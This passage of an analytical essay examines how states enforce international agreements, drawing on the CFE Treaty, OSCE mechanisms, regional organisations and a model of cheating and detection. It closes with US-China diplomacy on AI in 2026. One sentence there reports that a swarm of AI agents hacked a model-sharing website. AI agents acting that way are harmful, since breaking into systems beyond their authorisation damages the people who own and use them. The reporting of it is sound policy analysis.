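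NATO members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia kept that promise. Russia withdrew some of its equipment but left troops in Moldova and in Georgia's breakaway regions. It argued that ratification and the withdrawals were separate matters, and it complained that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had joined NATO without limits on the weapons their allies could station on their territory. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia completed ratification. Withholding ratification had worked in 1991, but by the 2000s Russia cared less about the treaty than about its position in Moldova and Georgia.

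### Violation, suspension and exit

A state can stop keeping a treaty in three legally distinct ways. It can break the rules while claiming to be bound by them, announce that it is suspending its obligations for a time, or withdraw under the treaty's own procedure. Russia did all three in turn, and the other parties treated each one differently.

Russia violated the treaty by keeping excess weapons in the flanks and troops in Moldova. In July 2007, after failing to win concessions at an emergency conference, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation in the treaty, effective 12 December. Russia then stopped supplying detailed data and refused all inspections.

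The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had no clause on suspension. In a legal note of July 2008, Russia argued that a state with the right to leave the treaty must also have the lesser right to suspend it temporarily. Verdragenbank's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the Dutch government's register of notices about the treaty, includes the note and objections from Britain, the United States, Turkey, Canada, Romania and the Czech Republic. Russia's argument has some logic, but a government that suspends a treaty without leaving it can refuse inspections and still attend meetings. Russia stayed in the treaty's Joint Consultative Group until March 2015.

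For four years NATO members kept applying the treaty to Russia. By November 2010 they had sent 90 notices of inspection, and Russia had refused every one, according to the U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011). In November 2011 the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and others stopped giving Russia data and stopped accepting its inspectors. They continued to observe the limits on their own weapons and to cooperate with the other parties.

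This penalty was mild and did not bring Russia back. The American report suggests that NATO took so long to impose it because none of the breaches posed a direct military threat to the alliance, although Russian troops on their soil mattered a great deal to Georgia and Moldova.

On 9 June 2023, sixteen months after launching a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another party to the treaty, Russia gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. Its reasons included Finland's entry into NATO, which it called the last straw. The withdrawal took effect 150 days later, on 7 November. It was lawful, and the United States and Italy both stated in notes on the Dutch register that it was consistent with the treaty's general right of withdrawal.

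NATO reacted more strongly to Russia's lawful withdrawal than it had to sixteen years of breaches. On the day Russia left, NATO's members announced that they would suspend the treaty altogether, because they would not accept limits that no longer bound Russia. They had told Russia in 2007 that the treaty did not allow suspension, so they now needed a legal ground outside it. Most of those that gave one relied on a general rule of treaty law that lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change in the circumstances on which it based its consent. One party's invasion of another is a stronger case for this than Russia's complaints in 2007. Several members also said that they had chosen suspension over withdrawal so that the treaty could one day resume.

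Belarus suspended the treaty in June 2024 and Kazakhstan in December 2025. That left only Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine without a formal notice on the register, and Ukraine had stopped applying the treaty when Russia invaded.

### What the inspections still showed

The treaty remained useful between the other parties long after Russia stopped cooperating. In 2010 NATO members inspected Ukrainian forces more than 20 times. Belarus, a dictatorship allied with Russia, allowed them five inspections beyond its quota if they paid for them. The yearly data showed that Ukraine cut its surplus artillery from 33 pieces to one in two years. They also showed that Azerbaijan, which was preparing for the war it fought with Armenia in 2020, exceeded its limits by more than 160 tanks and about 140 guns. Azerbaijan had declared the excess itself, and the other parties only complained.

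*Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (Hernández, 2023) quotes Graef's view that the treaty's value by then lay in its inspections and information, and no longer in its numerical limits. NATO countries kept applying it to Belarus until the war in Ukraine, and Poland stopped only in March 2023. But the inspections did not cover Russia, whose army mattered most.

For Russia the others had to rely on the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments that grew out of the Stockholm rules. Its last version, from 2011, requires notice of any concentration of 9,000 troops or more. The U.S. State Department (2023) sets out what happened when governments used it in the weeks before the invasion:

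- On 10 January 2022 Latvia asked to inspect an area around Bryansk, near Russia's borders with Ukraine and Belarus. Russia agreed, then cancelled on 21 January, citing Covid-19.
- On 11 February Ukraine asked Russia to explain its troop movements. Russia replied that it was not conducting any significant military activity that it had to report.
- Russia then declined to attend two meetings that Ukraine requested.
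- By 22 February it had more than 100 battalion-sized battle groups near Ukraine, almost 60 of them in three large concentrations. The State Department estimates that two of these had about 13,500 and 16,500 troops.

Russia invaded two days later. The danger was already clear, since satellites had tracked the build-up for months and the American government had publicly warned of an attack. Russia's refusals under the Vienna Document made its denials even less credible, but the document gave the other states no agreed response to a refusal. The governments that then imposed sanctions and delivered weapons acted outside it.

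### Consensus and the Moscow Mechanism

The Helsinki conference became a permanent body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), in 1995. It now has 57 members and decides by consensus. In March 2022 Russia refused to renew the mandate of the OSCE monitors who had watched the fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, and they had to leave. Russia later blocked Estonia's bid to chair the organisation in 2024.

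The consensus rule has one exception. In January 1992 the members agreed that they could act without the consent of a state guilty of gross and uncorrected violations, and they used this power that year to suspend Yugoslavia. The exception would not work against Russia, because Belarus could veto the decision. Hungary and Poland protected each other in the EU in the same way.

Starting an inquiry is much easier, because the Moscow Mechanism lets a minority of members send experts to investigate another member. The members created it at a meeting in Moscow in the autumn of 1991. OSCE's *Additional Ministerial Meeting held in Moscow* recounts that they also declared there that human rights commitments were not exclusively internal affairs. Under the text adopted by the CSCE, as the organisation was then called, one state first asks another to invite a mission. If the other has not set one up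 within ten days, or the mission fails to settle the matter, the first state can order an inquiry with the support of five more. If ten states see a "particularly serious threat" to human rights, they can skip the invitation, according to the Security and Human Rights Monitor.

A government accused under the Moscow Mechanism can keep the experts out of its territory but cannot stop the inquiry. Seventeen states used the mechanism over Belarus in 2020, after a disputed election and mass arrests, and 38 used it in 2022 over repression inside Russia. In January 2026, 24 states opened an inquiry into Georgia. In May 2026, 41 states opened one into Russia's treatment of Ukrainian children, the sixth use of the mechanism in response to Russia's aggression, according to *Special Envoy Carina Oedebrink statement on the invocation of the Moscow Mechanism*.

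The mechanism ends with the experts' report. Judging from earlier cases, Hummel (2020) predicted in *The Moscow Mechanism Initiated on Belarus* that nobody would act on the recommendations about Belarus. The OSCE could impose a penalty only by consensus, which would again give every state a veto. Shalva Papuashvili, the speaker of Georgia's parliament, sounded unworried when he heard of the inquiry into his country, saying, "Whatever mechanism they want, let them activate it" (Caucasus Watch, *OSCE Activates the Moscow Mechanism*, 2026).

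The reports can still matter outside the OSCE because they preserve evidence and come from experts no single government controls. In the UK government's *Joint statement on the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (2026), the states behind the latest inquiry invited the OSCE's human rights office to pass relevant evidence to national and international courts, which can punish individuals without a vote by the OSCE's 57 members.

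## The cases compared: values, sovereignty, state capacity and the gain from cheating

The OSCE's members can investigate a government against its will, but a single ally can block any penalty against it. In the Gulf, three governments punished Qatar for three and a half years without any independent investigation. Enforcement also varies within a single organisation. The EU fined Hungary over asylum but never voted on the wider charge that Hungary was abandoning democratic values. Individual rules are therefore easier to compare than whole organisations. The table sets out ten of them, with a column for each of the five questions from the first section.

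| Rule and case | Requirement | Who checks | Who decides | What happened | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADC, human rights (Zimbabwe) | Broad principles | Victims, by suing | A court, then the presidents | No penalty; the presidents closed the court | Moderate: trade and allies |
| SADC, coups (Madagascar, 2009) | No seizure of power | Coups are public | The presidents | Suspension until 2014 | Low to moderate |
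| ASEAN, peace plan (Myanmar) | Five loosely worded steps | An envoy | The other leaders | Summit ban for the generals | Low |
| ASEAN, no use of force (Thailand, Cambodia) | No attack on a member | Observers, if the armies admit them | Nobody | No penalty | Untested |
| ECOWAS, unlawful rule (The Gambia, Niger) | No taking or keeping power unlawfully | Breaches are public | The presidents | Jammeh fled; Niger endured sanctions, then left | Low for users of the CFA franc |
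| EU, ordinary law (Hungary, asylum) | Detailed laws | Commission, citizens, national courts | Court of Justice | Fines, taken out of EU funds | Very high |
| EU, basic values (Hungary) | Broad principles | Commission and Parliament | The other governments, unanimously | No vote; some funds frozen under other rules | Very high |
| GCC, non-interference (Qatar) | Vague promises | The accusers | The accusers | Blockade, lifted for few concessions | Low for a rich gas exporter |
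| Argentina and Brazil, nuclear material | Exact accounts | Each other's inspectors and the IAEA | Either government; the IAEA's board | No serious breach found | Moderate: suppliers' trust |
| CFE Treaty (Russia) | Numerical ceilings | Other parties' officers | All parties, by consensus | Complaints, then an end to data sharing | Low: 150 days' notice |

Some of these entries are rough judgments, especially in the last column, because only Russia and the Sahel juntas actually left.

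None of the penalties imposed required the violator's vote. Judges fined Hungary, ASEAN's other leaders went ahead without Myanmar, and NATO's members, acting as individual governments, stopped sending data to Russia. Where no penalty followed, the accused or its friends usually had a veto. This does not show that better voting rules would have produced more penalties, because leaders who are determined to punish a member tend to find a way around the consensus rule, as ASEAN's did.

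ASEAN's ban on using force is very clear, and the CFE Treaty defined a tank by weight and gun size, but this precision did not make the other members willing to act against violations.

A condition is necessary for enforcement if no group enforces rules without it, and sufficient if every group that has it enforces its rules. One good counter-example disproves either claim, so even ten cases can be useful. But ten cases cannot show how much a condition helps when it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

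### Shared values

Nathan argues that governments accept binding decisions only from partners whose values they share. Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks give a more general version of this argument in *A Theory of International Organization* (2019). No treaty can foresee every dispute. An organisation with one narrow task can specify most of what it will ask of its members, but a government that joins one with a broad purpose accepts obligations that others will define later. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks argue that governments will do this only where a sense of community gives them some confidence that other members will interpret the agreement in good faith.

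The table supports this argument. Only the EU lets a permanent court enforce a wide and growing body of law against unwilling governments, and its members had much in common when they set it up. SADC's leaders also signed an open-ended treaty, but they closed its court as soon as the judges interpreted the treaty in a way the leaders disliked.

Shared values can lead governments to act even where their rules do not require it. *Regional Organizations and Sanctions Against Members* (Hellquist 2014) recounts how other EU governments cut back their diplomatic relations with Austria in February 2000, after a far-right party joined its government. They ended these measures that September, when three appointed experts reported that isolation was strengthening Austrian nationalism. Hellquist thinks the memory of this has discouraged EU governments from punishing one another since.

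Countries can enforce some rules without shared values. Autocrats were among the keenest to punish Madagascar's coup, and Togo helped to remove Jammeh from The Gambia. But these rules were narrow, and it was clear to everyone what counted as a breach. A group may still need shared values before it will let outsiders enforce open-ended promises, but the evidence for this comes largely from one successful case, the EU, which also has more money and trade to bind its members than any other group.

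Shared values are clearly not enough. The Gulf's six monarchies never used their dispute commission, and solidarity among southern Africa's ruling parties protected Zimbabwe.

### Limits on sovereignty

States do not need to give up any sovereignty to punish a breach that everyone can see. The Gulf states closed their own borders to Qatar, and ASEAN's leaders stopped inviting Myanmar's generals. But among the cases in the table, members could reliably check secret or military facilities for hidden breaches only under the Argentine–Brazilian agreements and the CFE Treaty, which gave foreign inspectors a right to enter. ASEAN's observers are a weak substitute because they can go only where the Thai and Cambodian armies allow them.

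Transferring rights is not enough either, because a state can usually take them back. Russia stopped admitting inspectors, and Zimbabwe persuaded its neighbours to close their regional court. Hungary would find the EU's arrangement harder to undo, mainly because its own courts apply EU law and leaving would be ruinous. The limits states accept on their sovereignty also partly result from other conditions. Brazil, for example, accepted mutual inspections only after it had caught up with Argentina in uranium enrichment.

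### State capacity and the presumption of compliance

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought that scholars spent too much time on punishment. Their *On Compliance* (1993) starts by assuming that states tend to keep their agreements. They admit that nobody can prove this, because anyone measuring compliance would have to decide, for example, how far Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia offsets its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think the opposite claim, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, is equally impossible to test, since one can always find an interest that fits what a government did.

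They give three reasons for their assumption. First, governments have limited time and expertise, so once they have adopted a rule, officials follow it by habit without repeatedly weighing its drawbacks, and an official who proposes an outright violation has to do a lot of persuading. Second, no state has to sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and before a state signs, its ministries have usually argued over the text at length and adjusted it to suit them. Third, governments generally feel bound to obey the treaties they have signed.

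Chayes and Chayes argue that most breaches are not deliberate. They attribute them to unclear treaties, governments that lack the money or administration to keep their promises, and social or economic changes that nobody controlled. They would respond with talks, technical help and more openness. They consider penalties expensive, hard to organise and usable mainly against weak countries.

This explanation partly fits southern Africa, where SADC's missions ran short of money and its mediators still do. Ukraine's small surplus of artillery may also have been an administrative problem. But none of the well-known violations in the table looks like one. Zimbabwe's officials understood the land ruling, and Russia could have admitted the inspectors at any time. The comparison is a little unfair to Chayes and Chayes, since administrative failures rarely become well known.

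State capacity matters more among the states that enforce the rules. Senegal could invade The Gambia, but no member of ECOWAS was both able and willing to fight Niger's army. So at least one willing member must have the means to enforce the rules, but the rest can be poor. Capacity achieves little without willingness, as the wealthy Gulf states and the EU's failure to use Article 7 show.

### Why good compliance can mean shallow rules

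Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement, but reject Chayes and Chayes's conclusion that enforcement therefore matters little. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who supports cuts to music education. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras in her district now play easier music.

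States choose which treaties to join, and they avoid promises that they expect others to break. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Much of arms control looks shallow on this measure. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at about the number each side already planned to have. The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Even the Montreal Protocol, which limits the gases that destroy the ozone layer, came after most of the early reductions in those gases.

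In their model of two countries that both start with tariffs of 100 percent, the temptation to cheat grows much faster than the benefit of keeping the agreement as the agreed tariff cut gets deeper. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side would punish cheating by abandoning the deal for two periods. If the punishment lasts forever, the deepest cut that can hold is about 37 percent. No penalty available in the model would support free trade.

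Trade and European integration fit this pattern because members strengthened enforcement as the rules became more demanding. Under the old world trade rules, an accused member could veto the ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, authorises retaliation unless every member objects.

The CFE Treaty is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because it required deep cuts and contained no penalties. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may not have been much deeper than what would have happened anyway. This is plausible, but a critic could say it lets them reclassify any successful deep treaty as shallow.

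Downs and colleagues also doubt that violations are usually innocent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and the signatories cheated throughout the interwar years. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were well over their limit. Some American officials knew or suspected that Japan was cheating, but domestic politics discouraged a response. Downs and colleagues cite Fred Iklé, an American strategist who asked in 1961 what was supposed to happen after a state detected a violation. They argue that openness helps mainly because it allows others to react.

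Some of the compliance in the regional cases is less impressive because the agreements required little change. SADC's defence pact demanded almost nothing, so no member broke it, and Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear weapons that neither was close to building.

### Who gets punished

Researchers have also counted penalties across many more countries, nearly always for breaking promises about democracy. *The Punishment Phase*, a conference draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014), lists 95 suspensions from international organisations since the Second World War, 53 of them after a coup, a rigged election or some other political abuse. Counting each country at most once a year, it also identifies 2,395 cases between 1981 and 2007 in which a country slid backwards politically, including by declaring a state of emergency or treating its citizens worse. Between 55 and 105 countries did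 so each year, and organisations suspended about two.

Written powers to suspend members seem to matter little. Of the 229 charters examined, a third contained a suspension clause. Only 18 combined such a clause with a commitment to democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and only five of those organisations had ever suspended a member for political reasons. Other organisations suspended members without having a suspension clause.

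Their statistical analysis covers 1,673 of the country-years. Worse abuses made suspension more likely, but the probability of suspension differed by only 0.4 percentage points between a modest improvement in democracy and a modest decline. A previously suspended country was 29 percentage points more likely to face suspension after a new offence, although this result rests on just two countries. A country's wealth, population and closeness to the United States had no clear effect.

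The published version of the study, from 2019, reaches a firmer conclusion about power. *Replication Data for: Credible Commitments?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, reports that between 1980 and 2010 members protected geopolitically important states, above all those with a lot of oil. Organisations also suspended members less often when their size or voting rules gave more governments a chance to block the decision. The later version deserves more weight, but its difference from the earlier one suggests that the finding depends on how one measures geopolitical importance.

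Donno (2010), in *Who Is Punished?*, found something similar in how regional organisations reacted to election fraud in Latin America and the former communist countries. The organisations were less likely to act against important countries and more likely to act when election observers had been present. The observers' reports also influenced which penalty the organisations chose. Governments that would rather ignore fraud find it harder to do so once a credible outsider has published the evidence.

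That only works if the observers are honest. *The Rise of Authoritarian Regional International Organizations* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2021) describes "zombie" election monitors, whom groups of authoritarian governments send to approve rigged votes. It also finds that regional organisations with mostly undemocratic members have outnumbered democratic ones since 1950.

*Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2022) scores authoritarian governments from 1951 to 2010 by how undemocratic their partners in regional organisations were on average. A government whose partners were one standard deviation more authoritarian lost about 0.07 points on a ten-point democracy scale after one year and 0.31 after five. The analysis tries to account for the possibility that committed autocrats seek out one another. The result disappears when organisations are weighted by their members' wealth,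 which the paper attributes to most of the world's wealth being in democracies.

The study also covers 29 organisations whose members were, on average, never democratic, including the African Union, ASEAN, the GCC and the Warsaw Pact. Treaties commit 24 of the 29 to police cooperation, and 12 have intervened by force in a member state. In 2011 the GCC promised Bahrain and Oman at least $10 billion each and sent troops to Bahrain. Most of the study's categories record what treaties promise, so the counts probably overstate how much these groups do.

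Authoritarian governments can evidently cooperate on security, and a shared wish to stay in power may be the only common value they need. But this cooperation protects rulers from their opponents at home and rarely involves one ruler punishing another. Only four of the 29 organisations have treaty language against coups or other irregular changes of power. This is surprising, since coups are a serious danger to autocrats, and it is some evidence against the idea that any ruler has an interest in deterring them. Perhaps rulers who had taken power by force were reluctant to condemn it in writing.

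Hellquist compares the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, whose founders all wanted to protect new or fragile states from interference. By November 2013 the African Union had imposed sanctions in 12 episodes of unconstitutional change across ten countries. The Arab League first punished members for conduct at home in 2011, when it suspended Libya and Syria. ASEAN had never punished a member for such conduct. Few members of any of the three were liberal democracies, so Hellquist looks for the cause of the difference in how each group handled its first big crisis. African governments had joined in sanctions against apartheid South Africa, Arab governments had boycotted Israel as a would-be nation, and ASEAN's members had treated the wars in Vietnam and Cambodia as a warning against intervention.

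This history explains some things that interests do not. The African Union suspended Egypt, one of its most powerful members, within days of the 2013 coup, while the EU, the United Nations and the United States hesitated. An automatic rule with one clear trigger made it harder to make an exception for a friend. But the theory predicted ASEAN less well. In 2014 Hellquist thought collective punishment by ASEAN was a remote prospect, but in 2021 its leaders shut Myanmar's ruler out of their summits. The Arab League also suspended Libya and Syria without the unanimous vote that its founding pact requires.

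### A simple model of cheating and detection

Xinyuan Dai observes that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has dominated the study of international institutions since the mid-1980s. A version in which cheating may go unnoticed makes Jervis's conditions for cooperation more exact.

Suppose two governments make an agreement that can last many years. Each receives c in every year that both comply. A government that cheats while the other complies receives t that year, which is more than c. The other side detects cheating with probability p, and detection ends the agreement for good. From then on, each government receives d every year, which is less than c. Governments value a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit now. The discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, and is closer to 1 for more patient governments.

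A government that always complies receives c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to:

c / (1 − δ)

If it cheats once, it gets t now. After that, with probability p it faces collapse for ever, and with probability 1 − p it goes back to complying as if nothing had happened. Its expected total is:

t + δ × [p × d + (1 − p) × c] / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives:

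δ × p × (c − d) ≥ (1 − δ) × (t − c)

The right-hand side reflects the extra gain from cheating once. The left-hand side reflects what the government loses in later years, weighted by the chance of detection. Solving for p gives the lowest detection chance at which compliance pays:

p ≥ (1 − δ)(t − c) / [δ(c − d)]

The same threshold applies to a government that intends to cheat every year until somebody catches it.

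Suppose a government receives c = 3 in each period of cooperation, t = 5 in a period when it cheats, and d = 1 in each period after cooperation collapses, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. Complying forever is worth 30. Cheating once is worth 32 if undetected and 14 if detected, so its expected value is 32 − 18p, where p is the probability of detection. That falls to 30 when p is about 0.11, so this patient government will comply even if eight out of ten violations go undetected. For an impatient government with δ = 0.6, complying is worth 7.5, undetected cheating 9.5 and detected cheating 6.5, so p must reach about 0.67. If δ is below 0.5, the government will cheat even if it is sure to be caught.

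| Situation | c | t | d | δ | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient governments | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Impatient governments | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Cheap exit | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Very cheap exit | 3 | 5 | 2.8 | 0.9 | Above 1: impossible |
| Deeper rule | 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Deeper rule, impatient governments | 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.6 | Above 1: impossible |

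The numbers are invented, so only their direction matters. A high d represents easy exit, because a government that does nearly as well outside the agreement loses little when the agreement ends. The Sahel juntas were in this position, since they kept their currency and most of their trade. The deeper rule illustrates the argument of Downs and colleagues: everybody gains more from compliance, but the temptation to cheat grows faster.

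In practice, p has to mean the chance that the others both detect cheating and respond to it. All of southern Africa knew that Zimbabwe had defied the court. If the others are certain to notice a violation but have only a one in ten chance of responding, p is 0.1, which is too low even for the patient government in the first row.

The model also makes collapse the only penalty, whereas the EU fines a member and carries on. If a government caught cheating in one period pays a fine f in the next, it will comply when δ × p × f is at least t − c. In Hungary's asylum case the breach was public and the EU was sure to collect the money, so Orbán's government must have valued the policy at more than the fine.

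#### Where shared values could enter

Shared values could change every term in the model, and not always in a helpful direction.

Shared values might raise c, if governments are glad to see a rule kept for its own sake. They might also lower t, if cheating embarrasses a government before partners or voters whose opinion it cares about. With the first row's numbers, embarrassment that lowers t by 1, to 4, halves the detection chance needed, to about 0.06. If t falls as low as c, nobody needs to check, which is roughly what Adler and Barnett mean by a real security community.

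Governments that expect to remain friends may also have a higher δ. But one election or coup can change a government's values, as an election did in Hungary within a few years of its joining the EU.

The effect on p is less certain. Open societies with a free press and independent courts leak more, which makes cheating riskier. But friendly governments may see no need for inspections and may forgive the cheating they find, as southern Africa's ruling parties did.

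Shared values probably raise d, which weakens the deterrent, because friends have less to lose if an agreement collapses. If a treaty between the United States and Canada lapsed, neither would fear an attack. Rivals have much more to lose, so if they gained no more from cheating than friends do, they could in principle uphold an arms agreement with a lower chance of detection. In practice, rivals usually gain more from cheating.

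Money, inspectors or fear of an arms race can change the same terms, so nothing in the model implies that shared values are necessary or sufficient. But the other terms may not always make up for a lack of shared values.

#### What the model omits

Real inspectors sometimes raise the alarm when nobody has cheated. Suppose this happens with probability f in any year of honest compliance. Complying then becomes less valuable, because the agreement may collapse anyway, and the threshold becomes:

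p ≥ f + (t − c)[1 − δ(1 − f)] / [δ(c − d)]

If f is 5 percent and the other numbers are the same as for the patient governments, the required chance of detection rises from 0.11 to 0.21, and the agreement would last only about 20 years on average before a mistake ended it. Governments therefore have a good reason to investigate before punishing, as Thailand's army did with Cambodia's trenches.

Governments may also not believe a threat to end an agreement permanently. Everyone loses when an agreement collapses, including the governments that kept their word, so they may tolerate a breach, as NATO's members did with Russia for four years. Chayes and Chayes would call this sensible, since retaliating against a minor offence can start a long series of reprisals. But if governments expect a breach to be forgiven, p is lower than it looks.

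The model also leaves out domestic politics, because it treats each state as one person. Orbán gained politically from defying the Court, while the fines came out of Hungary's public budget. Alfonsín and Sarney gained from opening their plants because it strengthened them against their own generals. A leader who expects to lose office soon may also have a much lower δ than the country.

The model gives both sides the same payoffs. When payoffs differ, the agreement holds only if detection is good enough to deter the government more tempted to cheat. For example, if a weaker state would get a payoff of 1 after the agreement collapsed and a stronger one 2.5, the weaker state would comply if its chance of being caught were at least 0.11, but the stronger one would comply only if its chance were at least 0.44. Power also affects who can respond to cheating. Georgia and Moldova could do little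 about the Russian troops on their soil.

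## What governments have agreed on AI so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also reports a spoken agreement that humans must take part in military decisions. Neither government has accepted any limit on the models it may build, and each is powerful enough to withstand penalties that would hurt a smaller state.

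### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI.

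In Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the 2026 talks, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. They probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither had shown any wish to let a computer launch its missiles. The understanding also doesn't cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, treats such software as the greater concern because it could give leaders a false warning or push them towards escalation while a human still formally decides.

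The Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration in January 2025, and China could not make Washington continue it. In May 2026 Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to restart government talks on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua (2026), *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

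### The September agreement

Two events that summer made the subject more urgent and more awkward. In July a swarm of 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

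On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Chinese state media reported that the two teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Trump and Xi adopted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later.

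The US and Chinese governments published nearly matching texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump prefers the new term, but the Chinese text did not use it.

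The difference in wording may not matter much in a dialogue, but it would in a treaty. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so a rule on "super intelligence" could cover nearly every AI product or almost none. The CFE Treaty's negotiators avoided this kind of dispute by defining a tank by its weight and gun.

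The Chinese account of the leaders' conversation also went further than the joint commitments. According to that account, as quoted in War on the Rocks, the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and AI must stay under human control. Trump, meanwhile, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Neither government has publicly defined an "incident". Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents accidentally breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and found it unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. As of 17 November, public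 statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies.

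Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange due that month.

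Bessent gave a more specific account to the television channel CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that the presidents agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said the agreement covered "major military actions" and the launch of a "major military operation". The first, broader version would forbid a drone to choose its own target, while the second might allow it once a commander had approved the operation.

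VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Xi's published remarks are consistent with it but do not mention the armed forces. Bessent had just returned from the meeting and had little reason to invent a Chinese promise that Beijing could deny, so the leaders probably did discuss it. But they will have no text to consult if they later disagree about what they promised.

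Compliance with even a clear text would be hard to check. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An outsider who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision or just approved a computer's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Liao worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's advice unless their governments define which decisions people must make.

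Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi later that day. Their declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points and does not mention AI. The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps in the statement to limit nuclear arsenals or manage the risks.

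### Why analysts call these confidence-building measures

War on the Rocks argues that the September agreement is not arms control, because it would not restrain either country's AI development and has no verification or enforcement. It is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that rivals take to make misunderstandings less likely. Other examples include the Soviet–American hotline of 1963, which is the best known, and the troop notifications that European states began in 1975.

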